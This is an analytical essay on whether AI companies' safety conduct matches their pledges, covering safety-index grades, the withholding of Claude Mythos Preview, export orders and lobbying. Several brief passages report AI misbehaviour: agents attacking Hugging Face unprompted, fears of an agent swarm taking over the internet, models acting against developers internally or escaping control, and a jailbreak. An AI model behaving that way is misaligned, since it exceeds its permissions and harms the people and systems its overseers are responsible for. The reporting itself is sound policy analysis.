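The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index is meant to cover companies' conduct as well as their promises. The summer 2026 edition groups its 37 indicators into six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and accountability, and information sharing. Existential safety covers plans and research for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. The Institute's staff collected evidence on the nine companies up to 3 June 2026, mostly from public documents, and added survey answers from the five companies that responded.

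Seven outside experts then graded the companies from A to F in the domains they knew best. They graded against absolute standards, so every company could get an A, or an F. Each reviewer decided how much weight to give each indicator. The Future of Life Institute averaged the reviewers' grades to get a score for each domain, then averaged the six domain scores to get a company's overall score, on a scale where an A is 4.0 and an F is 0. The Institute's winter 2025 edition allows a comparison for every company except Mistral, which is newly included.

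| Company | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 | Existential safety, summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.67) | C+ (2.66) | D+ |
| OpenAI | C+ (2.31) | C (2.28) | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.08) | C (2.01) | D |
| Meta | D (1.10) | D+ (1.32) | F |
| Z.ai | D (1.12) | D- (0.88) | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.98) | D- (0.87) | F |
| xAI | D (1.17) | F (0.65) | F |
| DeepSeek | D (1.02) | F (0.47) | F |
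| Mistral | Not graded | F (0.33) | F |

OpenAI lost part of a grade because its score fell by 0.03. That drop means nothing, because the Institute had added two indicators and one reviewer since the winter, and either change could move a score by that much. xAI and DeepSeek each fell by more than half a point, which is too much to dismiss for the same reason. xAI went from a C to a D on information sharing and from a D to an F on governance, and for the first time since the Index began, it did not return the survey. Meta's score rose after it published a more detailed safety framework.

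The overall grade is only a rough guide to how companies treat catastrophic risk, because it gives current harms, which include privacy and watermarking, the same weight as existential safety. Converting the letter grades to numbers and averaging only risk assessment, safety frameworks and existential safety gives Anthropic about 2.1, OpenAI 2.0 and Google DeepMind 1.8. The order is the same, but Anthropic's lead over Google DeepMind shrinks by about half. Much of its overall lead comes from openness and governance, where Anthropic has published more.

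The reviewers noted that no company had run a human uplift trial on the flagship model under review. Such a trial is a controlled experiment that measures how much a model helps people do something dangerous. Almost no company had obtained an independent review of its safety tests. Only OpenAI disclosed how the timing of outside testing compared with its internal use of a model. The outside tests finished only after some period of broad use inside the company, so a model able to cause harm from within could have done so before they were complete.

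### Objections to the Index

The reviewers were already worried about AI before they graded the companies. The Institute has long campaigned for strong action on catastrophic risk, and Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that several panel members, including Stuart Russell, David Krueger and Tegan Maharaj, share its concerns. Some indicators have the same slant, such as whether a company endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence and whether it answered the Institute's own survey.

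This probably lowers everyone's grades, so a C+ from this panel might be a B from another. It matters less for comparisons between companies, unless the reviewers favour those that talk about risk as they do, which is possible. Anthropic, whose leaders often warn about extreme risks, came first, and Mistral, which the panel found the most dismissive of them, came last. However, Wang and colleagues also put OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in the top three, using yes-or-no questions that left much less room for sympathy. SaferAI also ranked Anthropic's framework first, but this doesn't independently confirm the panel's result, because the Institute used SaferAI's indicators and evidence to grade frameworks.

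A more serious problem is that all of these rankings rely on disclosure. A company that publishes a great deal will look better than an equally careful one that publishes little. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that companies control what they disclose, and that it is hard to tell poor transparency from poor safety. It can't verify companies' claims and has to assume that their official reports are true. Companies rarely reveal how much they invest in protecting model weights, so the Institute does not assess it, and the weakest of the White House commitments is largely missing from the Index as well.

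The Institute lists other limits. The indicators may give too little weight to things that are hard to document, such as a company's safety culture. Standard tests of how models behave miss many real harms. The reviewers' backgrounds affect their judgements, and letting them choose their own weights makes the grades less consistent. The Institute also keeps individual grades confidential, so readers can't tell whether a C means that everyone gave a C or that the panel split between B and D.

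Mistral made a different complaint, telling Axios that the Index penalises companies that release their models' weights openly, because their business customers decide how to adapt the models and which safety controls to build in. It added that letting a few companies decide privately what is safe for everyone is itself a risk, and that open models are a check on it. The first point is partly right. A developer cannot monitor a model that runs on somebody else's computers, and cannot easily stop customers from training out its safeguards. But a company that releases open models can still publish a safety framework or a whistleblowing policy, and test its models for dangerous abilities before release. Testing matters more for an open model, since nobody can recall it. Z.ai, Alibaba and DeepSeek also release open models, and all three scored higher than Mistral.

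Max Tegmark, who chairs the Institute, told Axios that companies' growing participation in the survey "shows that they care". But they may care mainly about their grades, since answering the questionnaire takes little effort and counts towards the result.

### Whether joining a pledge predicts better conduct

The chemical industry made a similar pledge a generation earlier. The main American trade association for chemical companies launched its Responsible Care programme in the late 1980s, after a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984. Members had to adopt codes of practice on safety and pollution, but in the programme's early years the association did not punish members that ignored the codes.

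*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), by Andrew King and Michael Lenox, compared members of the programme with other chemical companies, using the toxic emissions that plants had to report to the US government. Heavier polluters were more likely to join. Members did not then reduce their pollution faster than non-members, and some evidence suggested that they improved more slowly. King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation is difficult for an industry without explicit penalties. Companies with poor records had the most to gain from the programme's reputation, and the association did little to make them improve.

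The AI pledges share the main weakness of Responsible Care, which is that nobody expels or fines a signatory that breaks its word. Unlike in Responsible Care, the worst performers do not seem to have rushed to join, since the first companies to sign the White House pledge later scored better than those that followed. Governments also approached the leading developers first, and those companies have the most staff to write policies and the most reason to expect regulation.

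The Index allows a crude comparison for the Seoul pledge. The five companies that signed it and published a framework average 1.78, though one of them, xAI, received a failing grade. Z.ai and Mistral, which signed but did not publish, average 0.61. Alibaba and DeepSeek, which never signed, average 0.67. On average, then, signatories scored higher than non-signatories only if they also published a framework. Nine companies are too few to prove much, and the comparison is partly circular because the Index gives credit for frameworks.

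King and Lenox could measure the effect of Responsible Care because chemical plants had to report their emissions whether or not their owners had joined. Researchers have no such data for AI companies, so they compare documents instead. California's incident reports might eventually provide some, since frontier developers must file them whether or not they have signed a pledge. But the state may not publish enough detail, and serious incidents may be too rare to show which companies are more careful.

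## Holding back a finished model: GPT-2 and Claude Mythos Preview

Pledges and safety frameworks mostly concern models that a company hasn't built yet. A company that withholds a finished model has already paid to train it, and it loses possible sales from the first day. Outsiders can check whether a model is for sale more easily than they can check how much computing power a company devotes to safety, because anyone can try to buy the model. But they can't directly observe why the company is holding it back.

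### GPT-2 in 2019

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that wrote coherent paragraphs, and released only a much smaller version. The company explained in *Better language models and their implications* (2019) that it feared malicious uses, and called the decision an "experiment in responsible disclosure". It published larger versions in stages and released the full model that November.

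Critics called the decision a publicity stunt. KDnuggets' *Examining the Transformer Architecture* (2019) pointed out that OpenAI had cherry-picked the impressive samples it published, and other researchers complained that they could not reproduce the results without the code and training details. *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model*, an essay in the machine-learning magazine The Gradient, defended the decision, arguing that AI research could continue sustainably only if researchers considered how people might misuse the models they released.

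According to *How to Share Dangerous AI*, a newsletter article from the time, two Brown University graduate students with no background in language modelling replicated GPT-2 in August. OpenAI knew of five other groups that had done the same and had found no malicious use of the versions already available. Its caution may still have been reasonable, since nobody knew in February what people would do with the model.

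The GPT-2 delay is only weak evidence that OpenAI took catastrophic risk seriously, though. OpenAI was not selling the model, so it gave up almost no revenue by waiting. It lost some goodwill among researchers who valued openness, but the delay also brought it a great deal of attention.

Anthropic may have given up more with its first model. Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that the company had delayed the first version of Claude by roughly six months because it was unsure of the model's safety. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, four months before Claude came out, and took most of the new market. But the stated reason for the delay comes from Anthropic itself, after the event.

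### Who got Mythos Preview, and on what terms

Anthropic made a much more public decision on 7 April 2026, when it announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it did not plan to make the model generally available. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) explained that the model could outdo all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser, nearly all of them without human guidance. One flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, was 27 years old and let an attacker remotely crash any machine running it.

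An attacker and a defender need the same skill, so it matters who gets it first. Anthropic expected other developers to build similar models before long, and it wanted the organisations that maintain important software to fix that software first. It gave access to 11 launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations responsible for critical software. Anthropic offered them up to $100 million in free use. After that they would pay $25 per million tokens (short chunks of text) sent to the model and $125 per million it produced. The company also gave $4 million to groups working on open-source software security.

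The partners found flaws much faster than anyone could fix them. By 22 May, according to the first update to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), they had found more than 10,000 serious ones. Anthropic had also used the model to scan over 1,000 open-source projects. Outside security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic, checked 1,752 of the flaws the model had rated serious, and 90.6% were real. Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to the projects' maintainers, who had patched only 75. Some maintainers asked the company to send its reports more slowly. Many of the reports were recent, so the number of patches was bound to rise, but a head start helps defenders only to the extent that they can use it to fix flaws.

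### Nine weeks until a public release

On 2 June Anthropic extended access to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries. Anthropic predicted in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that many other companies would have comparable models within six to 12 months. It also wrote that a general release would need highly robust safeguards against misuse, which neither Anthropic nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built.

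One week later Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public, which had waited nine weeks for one. Anthropic kept a companion model, Mythos 5, for Glasswing partners, according to The Tech Outlook's *Anthropic suspends access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026).

Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 differ mainly in their safeguards. *How to Use Claude Mythos*, on the personal website mythos.one, reports that Anthropic describes them as the same model. Fable 5.1 declines risky requests about cybersecurity and the life sciences or passes them to another Claude model, while Mythos 5.1 is less restrictive for vetted users. Mythos Preview was still available only to Glasswing partners in September. In October, Anthropic set up three levels of access for security professionals, who can apply for the one that suits their work.

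This is a sensible way to release a model that can be used both to attack and to defend software. The timing is harder to explain, because a week before the launch Anthropic must have known roughly how good its safeguards were. Either its statement of 2 June was already out of date when it was published, or the company accepted weaker safeguards than it had just called necessary. Either way, its statements about readiness are less reliable, but it still kept its best model off general sale for nine weeks when no law required it to.

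### The June order against Fable 5

On 12 June, three days after Fable 5 went on sale, US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter ordering it to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals. The order applied inside and outside the United States and included Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to the Miami Herald's *The White House asks Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 days after release*. Anthropic responded by switching off both models for every customer.

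The government never published the order, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes, so its reasoning is known mainly through Anthropic. According to the company's account, as summarized in ypyl's blog post *Anthropic Suspends Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access* (2026), officials were worried about a jailbreak. Anthropic replied that the technique was narrow and had revealed only minor, previously known flaws that other public models could also find. It warned that applying the same standard to everyone would stop almost all new releases.

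Bloomberg's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) called the order an unprecedented use of export control law because it targeted the mere use of a model, while the law normally governs transfers of sensitive technology. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) reported that the department lifted the controls on 30 June, after 18 days. Anthropic had by then agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*.

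Most customers had no access to Anthropic's most capable models in April or in mid-June. Only the April restriction is evidence about the company's priorities, because Anthropic had no choice about the June suspension. Simply counting the models that AI companies withheld in 2026 would therefore give Anthropic too much credit.

Anthropic's objection to the order is not much more informative, because a careless company or a careful one that believed its safeguards were adequate would have protested. But Anthropic did say that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in law, as quoted in EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026).

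### What a delay costs

Anthropic's accounts allow a rough estimate of what it loses by holding a model back. The company had revenue of $16.956 billion from July to September 2026, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). In the prospectus for its stock market listing, it reportedly told investors that models less than six months old brought in more than 80% of that revenue. This comes to about $13.6 billion, or $4.5 billion a month.

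A delay actually costs much less, because most customers who cannot get a new model keep paying for an old one. The table shows how much Anthropic would lose each month if it had no recent models on sale, depending on how much of the $4.5 billion its older models still brought in.

| Share kept by older models | Monthly loss | Loss as a share of all revenue |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | $2.3 billion | 40% |
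| 75% | $1.1 billion | 20% |
| 90% | $0.5 billion | 8% |

Even these figures are too high for a delay to a single model, since other recent models would stay on sale. The bottom row is probably the most realistic for a delay of a few weeks. An investor note, PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026), estimates that a lead on benchmarks has a half-life of six to 12 months, whereas the cost of switching to another supplier does not fade. Companies that have built Claude into their software development are unlikely to leave over a short delay.

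The June suspension is weak evidence that suspending a model costs a developer little. Before the order, Anthropic expected second-quarter revenue of $10.9 billion, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO* (2026). Its actual revenue was $11.555 billion, although its newest models were unavailable for most of the quarter's last three weeks. The evidence is weak because customers had barely started using Fable 5, and the forecast may not have included revenue from it.

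The estimate for Mythos Preview depends on a guess about demand. Anthropic's revenue was about $8 billion during the nine weeks before Fable 5, assuming it was even across the quarter. If a general release of Mythos Preview would have raised that by 2% to 10%, the company gave up $160 million to $800 million in revenue. The lost profit would be smaller, since serving the model costs money. Even the low figure is significant, but Anthropic could absorb a loss anywhere in that range because its revenue was more than doubling from one quarter to the next.

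Withholding a model from customers does little to help a competitor overtake Anthropic, an outcome that would hurt the company far more than the delay alone. Anthropic could still use Mythos Preview in-house, and had been scanning open-source software with it for months. Restricting employees' use of a new model is a bigger sacrifice, because it slows the company's own research. It also addresses dangers that a restriction on sales does not, such as a model acting against its developer's wishes inside the company.

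In November, Amodei described recent "costly delays to both commercial release and internal deployment" at Anthropic, in a passage quoted in CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026). The company had paused the general release of new models because its classifiers against misuse were not good enough, and had limited internal use of another model while it improved its monitoring. The passage names no models and gives no dates, so outsiders cannot work out what these delays cost.

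### What Anthropic told its investors

Anthropic warned in its prospectus that safety measures could slow its progress compared with competitors and affect its revenue growth, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026). As an example, it cited a delay of more than a month in starting to train a new model while it strengthened protections against theft of the model's weights. This may or may not be the delay Amodei announced on 30 November.

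Companies can face lawsuits for misleading investors, which makes a prospectus more reliable than a blog post. But lawyers fill the risk section with everything that might conceivably go wrong, so a general warning that safety could reduce growth is weaker evidence than the specific delay. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz concludes that the company was playing down both the danger and its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. If he is right, Anthropic sounds more willing to make those sacrifices when it addresses the public than when it addresses the investors who would lose money.

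Anthropic's legal form gives its directors some room to hold back a profitable model. It is a public benefit corporation, and its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) explains that it must balance shareholders' financial interests with the interests of people its conduct affects and with its stated purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly. This protects directors who choose caution but does not specify how cautious they should be.

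### Other reasons to withhold Mythos Preview

Some sceptics suspected that Anthropic could not afford a wide release. InfoQ (2026) quoted a suggestion that the model might be extremely expensive. The prices are consistent with this: Mythos Preview cost two and a half times as much per token as Fable 5.1 did in September. Anthropic was also short of chips later in the year. In the third quarter it spent $5 billion on computing power under short-term contracts, which cost significantly more than long-term ones. If the company could not have served many more customers in April, it lost few sales by turning them away.

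A chip shortage doesn't explain which organisations Anthropic gave access to, however. A company with too few chips would normally raise the price or limit how much each customer could use. Anthropic selected organisations by the software they maintained, required the later ones to meet security standards, and provided much of the use for free. A shortage probably made the decision easier without being the main reason for it.

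Publicity is harder to rule out as a motive. InfoQ also described a Reddit discussion in which people compared the announcement to GPT-2's and asked whether it was marketing. Anthropic published a 244-page report on a model that most people could not buy, and *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* described this as a first for the company. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public, and it has reportedly told investors that its reputation for safety attracts business customers.

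But the danger was much better documented than in 2019. The UK's AI Security Institute reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated cyberattacks from start to finish. Mozilla used the model to find and fix 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Anthropic's previous best model. The independent developer Simon Willison (2026) supported the restriction in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*. Anthropic may have welcomed the attention, but this evidence shows that it did not invent the threat to get it.

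Fear of lawsuits could also have led Anthropic to hold back Mythos Preview. If criminals had used the model to shut down a hospital, the victims might have sued Anthropic. This motive is almost impossible to separate from concern about the harm itself, because both would lead a company to keep the model away from criminals. The two motives could lead to different decisions about catastrophes so large, or so hard to trace, that no court could make the company pay for them, and the Mythos decision doesn't show how Anthropic would act in those cases.

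The last alternative, that Glasswing was a sales programme for favoured customers, seems unlikely. Amazon, Google and Microsoft were all launch partners, and all three offer Anthropic's models through their cloud services. Free use followed by a high price is also a common way to sell software. But Anthropic had admitted only about 200 organisations by June, and some of them maintain free software and have little money to spend. A sales programme would have included many more of Anthropic's large customers. By the end of September, more than 11,900 customers had each brought in at least $100,000 over the previous year.

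Together, these motives make it more likely that a company indifferent to catastrophe would also have withheld the model. If half of all serious companies in Anthropic's position would have withheld it, and a fifth of the others, then an outsider who started at 50% should raise the probability that Anthropic is serious to 71%. The shares are guesses, but the result seems about right for a restriction that was voluntary, well founded and easy to check, though also short and probably affordable.

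### Refusing the Pentagon

Anthropic took a greater risk earlier in 2026, in a dispute over how the US military could use Claude. The Pentagon wanted permission to use it for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. Arab News' *Anthropic cuts access to powerful AI models over government ‘national security’ order* (2026) reported that in March the Pentagon labelled the company a "supply-chain risk".

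Anthropic's contract with the Pentagon was worth up to $200 million, less than 2% of its second-quarter revenue. The label put much more revenue at risk, because it could also drive away businesses that work for the military. Legal pressure can't explain Anthropic's refusal, since the government was pressing it to give in.

Reputation might explain some of it. Analysts at Fudan University in Shanghai argue that Anthropic has used its limits on military work to build an image of responsibility that strengthens its market position. Many employees and customers probably did admire the refusal. But defying a government that buys software, regulates exports and can exclude a supplier from defence work is a risky way to build a reputation, and Anthropic could have protected most of its image with a quiet compromise.

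The dispute is therefore good evidence that Anthropic's leaders will accept a serious loss for a principle. It is much weaker evidence that they take catastrophic risk seriously, because the two restrictions mainly protect civil liberties and keep people in control of weapons. A company could defend both and still rush to build a model it could not control.

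## What companies and their staff ask of governments

Anthropic resisted the government's wishes in its dispute with the Pentagon, but companies also ask governments to restrict them. Such a request can be a sign of seriousness long before any law exists. A law binds a company more tightly than a promise does, because the company can't rewrite it the way Anthropic could rewrite its Responsible Scaling Policy. A law also binds the rivals that companies cite as a reason not to slow down.

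Asking for a law, however, costs a company almost nothing in itself. The expected cost depends on how much the law would burden the company and how much the company's support raises the chance of passage. If a law would cost a company $500 million a year, and its endorsement makes passage 2 percentage points more likely, the expected cost of endorsing it is $10 million a year. Endorsing a bill that has no chance of passing costs nothing, however strict the bill is. Support for a moderate bill close to a vote can therefore be better evidence that a company takes catastrophic risk seriously than a call for a strict law that nobody has drafted.

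A company can also gain from regulation. If it already tests its models thoroughly, a law that requires testing mostly burdens its competitors. It may back a weak law to prevent a stronger one, or a federal law that cancels stricter state laws. Critics call this regulatory capture. Strictly, the term means that a regulator serves the industry it is supposed to control, but in arguments about AI it usually means that leading companies are seeking rules their competitors can't afford to follow.

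### The calls to slow down in 2026

On 4 June 2026 Anthropic became the first frontier developer to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). OpenAI endorsed the option of slowing or pausing within days, and Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, has said he would support a pause. The Future of Life Institute noted that every call depended on companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stopping at the same time under verifiable terms. No company offered to pause first, and the proposals did not define what would trigger a pause, what would end it or who would decide.

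The next call came from employees, in an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier", published on 28 July. It had 1,134 signatories on its first day, all of them at companies building frontier models, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026). The count passed 1,200 the next day (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). The signatories asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that ever becomes necessary, so someone who thinks nobody should slow down yet could sign in good conscience. OpenAI was just as conditional in its statement of support, reproduced in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, saying that the world may need to pace AI "at some point in the future" and that it hoped to contribute to work led by the US government.

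Dario Amodei, who had signed the letter, went further on 12 September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), writing that companies must slow the rate at which they make their models more capable. His reasons were that AI had started to speed up AI research and that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face and other targets without being asked to. He worried that in six to 12 months a similar swarm of agents could take over the entire internet. Under his plan, companies would give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and speed limits, and democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic promised to take only the first step on its own. Giving evaluators this access makes promises about pace easier to check but does not itself slow development.

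*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest AI developers endorsed a slower pace within nine hours that Saturday. Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk backed Dario Amodei's call, though their endorsements did not bind their companies. On 29 September, six AI companies signed a voluntary White House accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarizes its terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing.

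On 30 November Amodei outlined a federal law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and measures to control the pace of frontier AI development, including government power to block risky training. He still rejected a general pause as infeasible and undesirable. By then Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators, as it had promised in September.

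Amodei suggested a legal speed limit under which companies would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Anthropic's voluntary wait, which it will observe alone, is 14 days, less than a quarter of that. A company might choose the shorter wait because it sincerely feared being overtaken, or because it wanted credit for caution while giving up little. In either case, it still accepts some delay.

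### Positions on actual bills

A company's response to a bill tests these statements better than its essays do, because the company has to support or oppose specific duties. The table gives the positions of the leading American developers. "Federal override" means a national law that would cancel or block state AI laws.

| Company | California SB 1047 (vetoed September 2024) | California SB 53 (signed September 2025) | New York RAISE Act (first signed December 2025) | Federal override |
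|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Asked for changes, July 2024; cautious support, August 2024 | Endorsed, September 2025 | Co-founder raised concerns, June 2025; company welcomed it, December 2025 | Opposed a ten-year ban on state AI laws, June 2025; circulated a draft containing an override, October 2026 |
| OpenAI | Opposed, August 2024 | Asked California to accept compliance with federal or European rules instead, August 2025 | Welcomed it, December 2025 | Asked for one, March 2025 |
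| Google | Opposed, 2024 | None known | None known | Asked for one, March 2025 |
| Meta | Opposed, 2024 | Called it a step in the right direction, September 2025 | None known | Lobbied for the ten-year ban, 2025 |
| xAI | Musk supported it, August 2024 | None known | None known | None known |

SB 1047 was the hardest test because it was the strictest of the three state bills and the legislature passed it. Amodei gave his account of the fight in a December 2026 post on X, which the Chinese news site 凤凰网 translated in *一边训练Claude，一边给AI“踩刹车”？* (2026). He says every large AI company detested the bill, and Anthropic concluded early that it would almost certainly fail unless at least one of them was neutral. Amodei says he spent hours a day on the bill for several weeks, writing alternative versions and trying to persuade other companies to soften their opposition. Those companies decided that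 even the amended bill was too strict. Anthropic then published its cautious letter of support, and Amodei phoned the governor. He also says an investor made mafia-style threats to get Anthropic to oppose the bill outright.

This is Amodei's own account, given two years later, and the threat cannot be verified. The letters are public, and they allow a less flattering reading. In July 2024 Anthropic asked legislators to drop a planned state agency and most enforcement that would take place before a catastrophe, which made the bill less burdensome for Anthropic as well as easier to pass. But a company that only wanted to avoid regulation could have joined its competitors in opposing the bill.

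Support for the later laws is weaker evidence that companies take catastrophic risk seriously. Amodei says Anthropic drafted something stronger than SB 53, and that the bill's author had to compromise until at least one other large company was neutral. By the time New York acted, California already imposed most of the same duties, so OpenAI and Anthropic gave up very little by welcoming the RAISE Act. Anthropic says it then pushed for bills stronger than SB 53 in Florida, Tennessee, Utah, Louisiana and Massachusetts, and played a key part in the Illinois law.

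The Future of Life Institute's reviewers concluded in July 2026 that safety rhetoric "outpaces revealed behavior". They said that reassuring messages from the leaders of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI did not match the companies' commercial conduct and positions on legislation. They advised Google DeepMind and OpenAI to align their policy positions with their stated commitments. The table supports the criticism of OpenAI and Google, but the case is less clear for xAI, given Musk's support for SB 1047. The Institute stopped collecting evidence in early June, before the September statements and before the most awkward document in Anthropic's record became public.

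### Anthropic's draft federal bill

In October 2026 Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the bill would have let the government block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of casualties or damage above the thresholds in California's SB 53, and only if that risk came from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

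*Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) compares Anthropic's draft with the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan. Both would override the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois. An earlier version of the Obernolte–Trahan bill limited its override to three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). Anthropic's draft would also have stopped state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. To block one, the Commerce Department would have had to persuade a federal court, which would not have deferred to the department or to independent evaluators. The draft required the court to weigh the harm that blocking the model would do to the developer, its users and the public, but not the harm of leaving it on sale.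 Hashim credits the draft with good provisions on security, escaped models and automated AI research, but thinks it might have made a dangerous model harder to stop than it is now.

After safety advocates protested, Anthropic said it would revise its leaked draft of an AI safety bill (Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). Amodei later admitted that the override was too broad and that his staff should not have packaged the text as a complete bill. He had not read the draft. He wrote that some congressional offices had asked for Anthropic's June policy framework in legal language, and that the company never saw the result as a full proposal. But when the story broke, an Anthropic spokesperson had called the contents "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on".

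Amodei also says that Anthropic lobbies for exactly what it publishes, but at least one detail is hard to reconcile with this. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, the June framework proposed rating evaluators and assigning them to companies, so that no company could choose a lenient one. In the draft that Hashim describes, evaluators could certify themselves, and the Commerce Department could never set standards for them. The drafters may have been careless, but leaving a published safeguard out of the private version is still a bad sign, because outsiders normally see only the public version.

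Amodei has a better argument about the role of the courts. He thinks an agency with unlimited power to block models may become lax because it never has to justify its decisions, while one that must convince a judge will prepare its cases carefully. Anthropic had reason to want judicial review after June's unpublished order against Fable 5. The argument supports such review, but it is not a reason for a judge to hear only about the downsides of blocking a model.

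### Campaign money

Political donations are easier to compare than policy positions because they are measured in dollars and American law requires many donors to disclose them. Leading the Future, a campaign group that opposes most state regulation of AI and favours a single national standard, said it raised $125 million in 2025. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife gave $25 million of this. The other main donors were the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and its founders. The group chose Alex Bores, who sponsored the RAISE Act in the New York Assembly, as its first target. Meta set up its own groups and had reportedly committed $65 million to state races by February 2026.

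Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. Amodei says the donation is meant to counter Leading the Future. The sum is small for Anthropic, which by the third quarter was taking in that much revenue about every three hours. The choice of side matters more than the amount, because the donation made enemies among investors and politicians whose goodwill Anthropic would want as it prepares to sell shares.

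Brockman's donation was personal, and OpenAI says it does not fund such groups itself. The donation also came a year before Altman endorsed a slowdown, and people may have changed their minds during 2026. Amodei thinks pausing made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from the extra time. But outsiders judging what OpenAI's leaders want from government should give a $25 million donation more weight than a supportive post.

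### Does the charge of regulatory capture fit?

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", and *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reported that it was received coolly outside Anthropic. Anthropic had a plausible commercial motive. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) pointed out that the company was winning the AI race and preparing to list its shares when it called for everyone to slow down. If all companies wait equally long between models, the leader stays ahead, so the same proposal would be better evidence of concern if it came from a company in fifth place.

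But the leading company may also have the most to lose from a speed limit. If AI is accelerating AI research, the company with the best model extends its lead every month, and a compulsory wait takes away part of that gain. The November plan could protect or weaken Anthropic's position, depending on how quickly the lead would otherwise grow, which nobody outside the companies can measure well.

The history of SB 1047 counts against the broad version of the charge. OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed the bill, though they should have welcomed it if strict safety laws protected large AI companies from small ones. Meta and Brockman later spent money supporting candidates who favour lighter regulation. Amodei says he read the economic literature on capture during the fight over the bill and concluded that capture is real in some industries, but that critics of AI regulation apply the idea in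 a way that makes almost no sense. The main duties in the state laws also don't apply to start-ups.

The charge fits Anthropic's October draft much better. As federal law, the draft would have cancelled state rules, left evaluators without standards and made the government sue before it could stop a release, all of which would have suited every large developer. Hashim suspects that Anthropic was protecting itself after a capricious administration had singled it out. That motive is more sympathetic than greed, but the bill is equally weak either way.

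### Rivals, antitrust law and the need for a statute

The companies' best defence is that none of them can safely slow down much on its own. Each might prefer everyone slowing down to everyone racing, and still do better by racing whatever the others do. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and it explains how a sincere executive could call for restraint and also approve a larger training run. The argument is weaker for short delays, as Anthropic's six-week pause suggests.

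Competitors normally escape such a dilemma by agreement, but American antitrust law forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and a pact to release better products more slowly looks like one. In his September essay, Amodei called some useful forms of coordination "legally challenging" and said they would need government support. On 18 September, six days after the joint endorsements, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Musk's renamed AI company. According to the Associated Press, the plaintiffs alleged that the leaders' public support for slowing down amounted to an illegal agreement. The suit shows that even talking about a joint slowdown carries a legal risk, although a complaint does not establish that anyone broke the law, and companies remain free to decide independently to slow down.

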